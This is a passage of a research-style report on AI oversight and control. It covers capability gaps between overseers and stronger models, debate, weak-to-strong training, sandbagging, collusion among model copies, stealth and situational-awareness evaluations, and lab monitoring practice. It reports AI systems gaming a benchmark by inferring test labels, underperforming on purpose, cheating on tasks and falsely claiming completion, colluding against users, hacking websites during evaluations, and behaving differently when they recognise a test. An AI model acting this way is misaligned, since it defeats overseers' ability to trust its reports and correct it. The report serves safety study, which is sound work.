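Repeated checks of the same piece of work are a different case, because one successful check is enough to catch a mistake. Assuming that these checks are independent is clearly too optimistic. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models checks that share blind spots. If an overseer can never recognize 20% of a model's mistakes, it will miss the same 20% however many times it checks.

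Chatbot Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of general ability. They record which answers people like, so a model can gain points by giving friendlier or better organised answers without getting better at catching a saboteur.

The models are also old. Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025, and the strongest model they used was a version of GPT-4o. Their age matters most where the overseen model's rating was flat. Under the paper's framework, a flat rating may mean that a model has nothing left to gain or that it is still too weak to play the game well. If the models in the simulated escape were too weak, newer ones may have reached the point where their ratings start to climb.

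Real-world use has not filled this gap in the evidence. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a frontier lab using methods such as debate in production.

### Honest mistakes by stronger models

Later experiments have mostly looked at one part of the problem at a time. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) left out deception and had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers got worse at spotting mistakes as the models they were checking got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, caught 68% of the wrong maths answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

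Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. Strong models are more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the checker has less to notice. A better checker helped on problems of medium difficulty, but much less on the hardest ones. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o was not much more useful as a checker than a model with 7 billion parameters.

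This doesn't necessarily mean that more mistakes get through. Suppose the weak model gets half its answers wrong and the strong one gets 10% wrong. At the catch rates above, the checker would miss mistakes in 16% of the weak model's answers and in about 8% of the strong one's. The strong model would still be safer to rely on. This calculation doesn't hold for a scheming model, because such a model can choose which answers to get wrong.

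*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models can check solutions to difficult maths problems. People spent more than 500 hours marking each step of model-written solutions as right or wrong, and the researchers then asked other models to do the same. The weaker ones failed by approving almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in solutions by stronger models. But models were generally better at judging their own steps than at getting them right, which suggests that an overseer can be somewhat weaker than the model it checks, though it probably still needs a minimum ability to solve such problems itself.

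A weak overseer can also do damage if it is allowed to change the work it reviews. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and had each model review and, if necessary, rewrite the other's programs without running them. Opus solved 91.4% of the problems alone and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%. Opus's reviews raised GPT-5.5's success rate to 89.7%, but GPT-5.5's reviews lowered Opus's to 82.8%, because GPT-5.5 fixed 3 programs and broke 13.

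GPT-5.5 raised the success rate of its own programs to 84.5% by reviewing them, but it could not improve work above its own level. A reviewer that could only flag problems would have done less harm, although someone would have had to deal with its false alarms. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) found that several weaker overseers together could hold a misaligned agent's rate of violations close to a chosen target, provided that the agent always had a safe default action and the system later received feedback on which actions had caused harm.

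### Detecting deception

The framework of Engels and colleagues predicts an overseer's skill from its general ability. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, found that this can go badly wrong for individual models. They had ten models play 14,000 games of a smaller version of Mafia, in which a detective knows who the Mafia player is and has to convince a villager who knows nothing. They describe the result with this formula:

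log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here p is the chance that the Mafia player wins, m is that player's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is how well the villager can tell truth from deception. If v is zero, the villager does no better than chance, however honest and clear the detective is.

The best villager was Grok 3 Mini, a small, cheap model that was right 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which is much more capable in general, was right 50.6% of the time. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine monitoring models and likewise found no detectable link between a model's ability and how far it fell short of the best possible score, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest link. General ability may still predict an overseer's skill on average, as Engels and colleagues found, but a lab choosing an overseer should test it on the actual job.

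*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle had added Werewolf, a variant of Mafia, to their public tests. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the leaderboard, but it gives each model a single rating for both sides of the game, so it cannot show whether models are improving faster at detection than at deception.

### Debate with newer models

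In debate, a capability gap between the judge and the debaters can be useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup in which a strong model answered coding and logic problems, a copy of it acted as a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answers were right. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of judge and strong model, including Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. In those three, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

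The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Being better at solving problems was not enough. A critic whose solve rate was 8.5 percentage points above the judge's helped, but another with a 13-point lead did not. These results come from only five pairings, but a lab could easily test its own models the same way before relying on debate.

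The format of a debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge's verdicts to train a stronger model. With a weakened judge, adding one more turn for rebuttal brought the trained model's accuracy almost back to the level reached with a normal judge and the shorter debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two sides work through their disagreement together instead of arguing to win. Compared with ordinary debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results about 3% worse. The best format may therefore depend on the size of the capability gap.

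People may gain more from debate than weaker AIs do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges chose the right one of two statements 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. They started below chance partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, did not help.

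Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. The human judges improved more but were still wrong about four times in ten. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

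## What besides the capability gap decides whether oversight works?

Besides the capability gap, successful oversight depends on how easy the work is to check and on whether the overseer shares the strong model's blind spots. Experiments show that a weak model can supervise a much stronger one on at least some tasks. There are also good reasons to doubt that a copy of the strong model would make an excellent overseer, even though the two are equally capable.

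### Weak labels for a strong model

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from examples labeled by a weaker one. The student can become better than its teacher because it has often picked up most of the relevant ability already, and the labels only have to indicate which ability to use. Similarly, a fluent French speaker could tell from ten sample sentences that someone wanted translations, even if two of the samples were wrong.

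Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR. This compares the student with its teacher and with a ceiling, which is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels:

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 75, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as good as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

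OpenAI's superalignment team used this measure in its 2023 experiments, and later researchers treat its method as a baseline to beat. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported a much higher score. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

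Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which came up with their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Several of the agents' methods used what the strong model had already learned to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. One kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's way of grouping similar texts, and reached 0.75. Another also rewarded the student for choosing the same answer when the order of the two options was swapped, which can be checked without knowing the right answer. That method reached 0.93.

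The score of 0.97 is probably slightly too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so were partly optimising for the test itself. They also cheated. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, which bypassed the teacher. Some agents worked out a few of the correct test labels from changes in their scores. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but they had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

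The methods also did not always work on other tasks or models. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method reached 0.94 on a separate set of maths problems and 0.47 on coding. Another leading method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it raised the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured Sonnet 4's own preferences too crudely for the method to correct the labels. They may be right, but they tried only one way of measuring those preferences.

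A weak teacher can bring out nearly all of a stronger model's ability on at least one task, when both models are small. It would be harder to know whether this had worked on a model more capable than any person. Calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR) requires knowing how well the stronger model performs when trained on correct labels, and there may be nobody who can provide those labels.

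### A model that underperforms on purpose

The Qwen student had no reason to resist its training, but a scheming model might, and it could do so by sandbagging. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes a 2026 study of sandbagging by researchers from Redwood Research, Anthropic, the University of Oxford and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They trained an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters to give plausible but wrong answers to difficult questions in maths, science and programming. They then tried to restore its performance using much weaker supervisors, one of which had 8 billion parameters.

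The researchers recovered between 88% and 99% of the model's full performance, even with the weakest supervisor, by training the model to imitate the supervisor's answers and then rewarding it for answers the supervisor approved of. Rewards alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that fooled the supervisor. Imitation broke the model's habit of answering wrongly, so it then tried some correct answers, which the rewards could reinforce.

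A few reliable answers could also make up for a weak supervisor. Training the model to imitate ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99% of its performance. This is encouraging for labs because experts may be able to check ten answers carefully even when they couldn't check ten thousand.

All this works only if the model can't tell training from real use. When it could, the share of performance that training recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science. The limit depends on how well the strong model understands its situation, a different ability from being good at maths. A lab could therefore have a fairly capable supervisor and still fail because its training environment looked artificial.

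Researchers had also trained the sandbagging model to underperform, and the habit may have been shallower than one that emerged without deliberate training. The tasks were short, and a model working on a long research project would have many more chances to make a subtle mistake on purpose.

### Work that is easier to check than to do

Wen and colleagues spent much less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. In August 2026, two of the same researchers took part in a larger test of whether people can rely on research they would have struggled to do themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and making things up. The agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks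 for each fault, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden.

For each of the ten faults, the agents' best method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

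People did not need to be as good as the agents at inventing fixes, because a benchmark score showed whether each fix worked. They still had to choose good benchmarks. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalise. A lab in this position needs overseers who are good at designing tests, even if they are much worse than the strong model at nearly everything else.

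Relatedly, Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that much safety research consists of experiments, like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* adds that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly, and sometimes need help from AI only because there is so much to read. That volume may already be enough of a problem, as METR's experience with 1,300 transcripts suggests.

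### Capable overseers that miss things anyway

An overseer who expects an AI to be right may not look hard enough for mistakes. In two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants had help from an AI that was right 75% of the time, and the researchers told them it was correct most of the time but not always.

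In the first experiment, 192 people answered each question, discussed it with the AI, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the AI. Showing people arguments for both answers beforehand did not improve their overall accuracy, though it did help when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer matters most.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong, and even when they earned a $15 bonus for each question they got right. They may have treated any fact that supported part of the answer as support for all of it.

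Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as the freelancers. But the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that seeing the AI's answers made some capable people less accurate.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and an AI did better together than either did alone. The pairing probably helped partly because the people knew some things the AI did not and relied on it for the rest. This advantage shrinks as models learn more, so overseers will increasingly need to judge answers without independent knowledge of the subject.

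An overseer may also lack the evidence it needs. In *The Oversight Gap*, more capable monitors did not consistently miss less, but monitors did far better once they had both the right information and clear instructions for using it.

Some of the information overseers need can't be gathered safely. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers can't give a dangerous model a real chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real situation. Even an overseer as capable as the strong model would have to make that judgment from the same evidence.

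### When the overseer is a copy

Copies of one model are equally capable, but they may cooperate against the people using them. *More than Independent* (2026) studied groups of models that had opportunities to share answers. Every model colluded more as the number of copies increased, but more capable models did not necessarily collude more. Telling the copies not to share answers reduced collusion in most models. Groups that mixed two models also colluded less than groups of copies.

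How often pairs of copies colluded was enough to predict the rate in groups of up to 16. In larger groups, most models colluded more than predicted because copies also responded to what others had written. A lab that tested two copies and found little collusion could therefore badly underestimate collusion in a team of hundreds.

So a lab may sometimes do better with a weaker overseer. Suppose a copy of the strong model would catch 90% of sabotage if it tried, but colludes with the saboteur half the time, so it catches 45% overall. A weaker model from another developer that catches 60% and never colludes is a better overseer, despite the larger capability gap.

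Copies can also mislead people without colluding, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that writes ten papers, each providing evidence that its successor is not scheming. Suppose a lab begins with a 20% suspicion that the successor is scheming, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the successor is not scheming. If the papers were independent, they would reduce the suspicion to about 1 in 236,000.

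But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If the papers are worthless in that case, the suspicion should be about 2%. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would not lower it much.

Debate does not yet solve this problem, because it assumes that a conclusion follows if every step is sound. A safety assessment usually combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and the judge has to know how their uncertainties are related. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, say that existing methods can't work out these relationships well.

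### Bad research that nobody catches

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth criticizes AI control, the field that studies how to use powerful models safely even if they are working against their developers. He thinks poor safety research is a greater danger than deliberate deception.

Wentworth imagines that AIs roughly as capable as people will arrive first and speed up research, and that superintelligent AIs will follow. He expects most of the risk to come from superintelligence, so the most important job of the earlier AIs is to work out how to make it safe. He fears that they will produce "slop", research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the research by building a superintelligence, because that would mean taking the risk the research is supposed to remove. In his scenario, a lab wrongly concludes that it has solved the problem,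 builds a superintelligence, and discovers the mistake too late.

This can happen without any scheming. A model that flatters people may tell researchers that their favourite ideas will work. If they ask it to find flaws in its own proposal, it may offer reassuring arguments, since this is easier than solving the problem. Evidence that the model is not scheming would not rule this out, because an honest model can still be wrong. Wentworth accepts that a 2% to 20% chance of successful scheming by early AIs is sensible, but believes that most of the danger lies elsewhere.

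If he is right, capability parity with a trusted model is less valuable than it seems. Even an overseer that the lab trusts completely, and that is as capable as the model that wrote the research, could be wrong about the same thing as that model.

Some evidence supports this view. Greenblatt, who works on AI control, writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that AIs seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially when the work is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. People can often catch such behaviour in code, but it would be much harder to spot in an argument about superintelligence.

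Bowkis and colleagues also explain why mistakes by AIs doing research may be harder to find than mistakes by people. Training rewards models for work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test", which could reveal the test to the model being tested. Later experiments eventually expose most errors in physics, but the first clear sign of an error in AI safety research might be a misaligned model that a lab has already deployed.

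Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had described the main limits of AI control fairly, but had not shown that it should receive less than about 20% of safety research effort. He argued that a scheming AI that escaped or sabotaged research on a large scale would make everything else harder. He also considers finding ways to get useful research out of scheming models to be part of AI control. Eight months later, Wentworth answered that the two still had not debated their central disagreement. Unlike Shlegeris, Wentworth expects scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or relatively easy to fix.

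One reader assumed a 10% risk of disaster from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence, and concluded that both problems deserve billions of dollars because humanity has to survive both. On these assumptions, the overall chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%. Doubling the odds of surviving early AI raises this to 0.95%, while doubling the odds of surviving superintelligence raises it to about 1.8%. Both problems may be worth the money, but if progress on each is equally expensive, the numbers support Wentworth's priorities. They might not if the estimated risk from superintelligence were much lower.

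Another reader asked whether people could judge AIs by their work in fields such as physics, where results are easier to check. Wentworth answered that the same AI could make real breakthroughs there and still produce slop about alignment, because training rewards correct answers only where people can recognise them. This seems plausible, but it does not show that all safety research is equally hard to check. For example, the experiments by Chen and colleagues had clear scores, although a good score on known faults is far from a solution for superintelligence.

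The control researchers in the discussion do not claim that their methods would work on a vastly superhuman AI. One of them quotes a claim from an earlier essay that such methods depend on a small enough capability gap between the strongest AIs and their trusted overseers, both human and AI. The researchers would prefer to hand safety work over to AIs before AIs become superintelligent, but the AIs given this work would have to be good at the research that Wentworth expects AIs to get wrong.

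Researchers could measure part of this problem now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AIs research questions that people answered only after the models' training data ended, so the correct results are known but the models have not seen them. They also suggest asking one team to hide errors in a set of papers and another team to find them with AI help. This would show which errors reviewers miss, at least in fields where someone already knows the answer.

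## How large is the gap now, and how fast could it grow?

To measure the capability gap, a lab has to know how capable its strongest model is and which is the strongest model it can still trust. Benchmarks give a rough answer to the first question. The second is harder because labs usually trust a model on the grounds that it is too weak to scheme, and it is less obvious with each new release that this is true.

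### Tests of whether a model is too weak to scheme

Shlegeris suggested testing for this with a quiz, but Google DeepMind has since built more practical tests. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues ran them on seven models current in spring 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five tests measured stealth, the ability to work out how oversight operates and act without getting caught. Eleven measured situational awareness, the ability to work out one's own circumstances and use them.

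In each stealth test, a model had an official job and a secret second aim while a monitor watched its actions. It passed if it did better than the top half of the people who tried the same test. In the awareness tests, the model had to discover a restriction nobody had told it about, such as a cap on the length of its answers, to finish its task. It passed if it succeeded in more than 20% of attempts.

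Phuong and colleagues argue that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. A developer can therefore rule out such harm as long as

stealth tests passed < 4 of 5, or awareness tests passed < 9 of 11

The 2025 models passed two of the stealth tests and three of the awareness tests, well short of both limits. On one stealth test they failed, the models averaged below 20 out of 100, while the best people scored 76. The models did much better at misleading people. Participants choosing between two job applicants almost always picked the better one when working alone. When a secretly hostile assistant advised them, they picked the worse one 35% to 56% of the time. Two Gemini models were at least as good at misleading participants as human researchers playing the same role.

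The exact limits are somewhat arbitrary, as Phuong and colleagues admit, and some of the comparisons with people involved only five participants. The researchers also tailored their instructions to Gemini, so they may have underestimated the other models. The argument also depends on developers watching an AI at least as closely as companies watch their employees, which may be difficult when thousands of copies of the AI each work much faster than an employee.

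The researchers meant their conclusion to cover each model and its immediate successors, and several generations have followed. Situational awareness seems to have improved a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's newest model on a task where cheating was easy. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

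This was a quick experiment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also doesn't show that Fable 5.2 can recognise a test by itself, because the added line gave the test away. Anthropic's audits suggest that it often can. The company uses tools that read a model's internal computation to judge whether the model treats an audit as a test and lets this affect a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

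There is less evidence about stealth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report of test results released with the models in September, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which concludes from its tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

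Originally, either a lack of situational awareness or poor stealth was enough reason to trust a model. It no longer looks safe to assume that models lack situational awareness. If we can't assume that, trusting models because of what they can't do now depends almost entirely on their being bad at stealth. None of this proves that a 2026 model would pass four of DeepMind's five stealth tests.

### Do Anthropic's strongest models lack covert capabilities?

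Anthropic made essentially this argument in its August 2026 risk report, which covered its models as of July 15. The strongest were Model 2 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought they probably lacked covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate them and prevent harm.

The evidence came from tests of four skills. Anthropic found that its models were bad at doing complex reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only on carefully chosen occasions.

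The claim matters so much because Anthropic treats a lack of observed scheming as evidence that there is none. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely monitoring was to catch a scheming model. Suppose a lab starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is scheming, and months of monitoring turn up nothing. If monitoring had a 95% chance of catching a schemer, the suspicion should fall to about 0.6%. If it had only a 20% chance, the suspicion should still be about 8%.

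Mowshowitz points out that the evidence for the claim comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and hide them. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI.

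Outside reviewers have had few ways to check the claim. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from an internal version of the report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but could not repeat its measurements. An earlier METR review from March, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

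METR later had much greater access when it reviewed a different part of the August report, on AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic denied. Although this disagreement is about research ability rather than stealth, it matters for the covert-capabilities claim because it suggests that a lab can struggle to tell when its own models have reached a given level.

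Part of the problem is that some tests have become too easy for the models. Trust by incapacity requires an upper limit on what a model can do, and a test the model finds easy cannot provide one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". METR (2026) had the same difficulty in June, when it gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its ability from these tasks alone. METR judged from other evidence that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend.

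Anthropic has become less confident too. In April it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "very low". In its August report it raised this to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it more uncertain. It also acknowledged, among the report's limitations, that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models get larger and that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

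The claim was probably true of July's models, because hiding a coherent plan across many monitored actions is much harder than passing a single test. It is less certain for the models Anthropic has released since, which seem better at recognising tests and completing hidden tasks.

### Three possible sizes for the gap

The gap is zero if the claim holds for a lab's strongest model, because that model is then trusted. Otherwise, the gap depends on how far back the lab has to go to find a model weak enough for the claim to hold.

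One candidate for the trusted model is Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic said it believed that neither Opus 4.6 nor its earlier frontier models could reliably hide coherent misaligned goals across heavy use. A more cautious lab might use the models from spring 2025, which failed most of DeepMind's tests.

| Strongest trusted model | Reason for trusting it | Time behind Fable 5.2 |
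|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 itself | The covert-capabilities claim still holds | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's judgment in April 2026 | About 9 months |
| A model like Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepMind's tests | About 20 months |

The gap could be larger than even the last row shows. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, people would also have reason to doubt its judgment about Opus 4.6, because both judgments relied on similar evidence. The gap would then be unknown, and the table only shows how large it would be under particular assumptions about which older models are safe.

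### Which models do the monitoring?

Labs have to choose monitors without waiting for an answer. In March 2026 OpenAI said its most powerful models were monitoring its internal coding agents. The main monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read everything an agent saw, did and wrote in its reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. An OpenAI researcher added that several monitors, including some older models, checked each session.

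Anthropic relied more on older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 was considerably less capable than Model 2, because the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next big model, was larger than the steps between earlier releases, and Model 2 was stronger than Mythos Preview.

A model's class doesn't reliably indicate the size of the gap, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, only three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. If Anthropic used Opus 5.5 as a monitor, the monitor would be about as capable as Anthropic's strongest released model, but also about as hard to trust.

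Readers objected to OpenAI's choice to use the strongest models as monitors, because a monitor of the same kind as a scheming model might decide not to report it. The OpenAI researcher agreed that the company needed to watch for collusion, but thought using the strongest models was right on balance. The main misbehaviour OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to. A monitor with the same obsession would presumably try to complete its own task of reporting misbehaviour.

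Older models are not necessarily a cheap alternative. One reader noted that the GPT-5 models were among OpenAI's cheapest ever per unit of text, whereas GPT-4 cost more. OpenAI also has small, cheap versions of its current models, but it trains them to imitate the larger ones (distillation), so they might pick up the same faults.

OpenAI's argument is convincing for the misbehaviour it has seen. The company had found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging by March, but this is weak evidence against scheming, because most of it comes from monitors that might be scheming themselves. Running older models alongside the strongest one is a sensible compromise. The strongest model will catch more of the difficult mistakes, and an older model that is too weak to scheme is unlikely to hide the strongest model's misbehaviour.

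### Measuring the gap in months

Release dates give only a crude measure of the gap, because some models improve on their predecessors much more than others. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale by the research group Epoch AI that merges many benchmark results into one measure of ability, allows a better comparison. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A gap on the index therefore converts into time like this:

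gap in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ 14

In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate of progress, a 5-point gain takes about 4.3 months. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, so a gap of several months between two labs can disappear within days.

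If Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 were both on the trend line, the nine months between them would correspond to a gap of 10.5 points. The actual gap is probably larger, since Fable 5.2 scored above the trend.

Anthropic also has its own version of the index, so it matters which version a score comes from. The company had to revise its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview the day after publishing it, to clarify which figures came from the internal version and which from Epoch's public leaderboard. On the internal version, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. That would imply about 18 points a year, so a point on Anthropic's scale doesn't seem to equal a point on Epoch's.

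A single number can also hide large differences between skills. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the internal index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may have built it for internal work without giving it a wide range of general skills. The research score is probably the better guide for an overseer that has to review research code, and by that measure Model 2 was much more than a month ahead.

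### How fast are the strongest models improving?

The 14-point trend is an average, and progress is sometimes much faster. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it acknowledged that the jump in capability weakened one of its arguments for trusting the model. The company had reasoned that if earlier models showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals, a new model from a similar training process probably had none. The more the new model differs from the old ones, the weaker this argument is. A jump in capability therefore widens the gap and makes the new model harder to trust.

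Mythos Preview improved more at some tasks than at others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding them. A lab could face a gap of a few months on most tasks but nearly a year on one that matters for security.

Progress could also speed up for longer if AI does more of the research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied this at Anthropic in October and estimated that AI was speeding up the company's AI research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had reported in September that its measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below that threshold, but its range extends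 well above it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

Outsiders cannot easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

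Making research 1.9 times faster may not make the index rise faster by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI researchers cannot produce simply by working faster. AI was also already helping with research while Epoch measured its trend, so the 14 points a year include some of the speed-up.

Forecasts of AI progress differ. Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term to mean, roughly, AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The researcher Ege Erdil was more doubtful in *AI researchers debate what we should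 do next* (November 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

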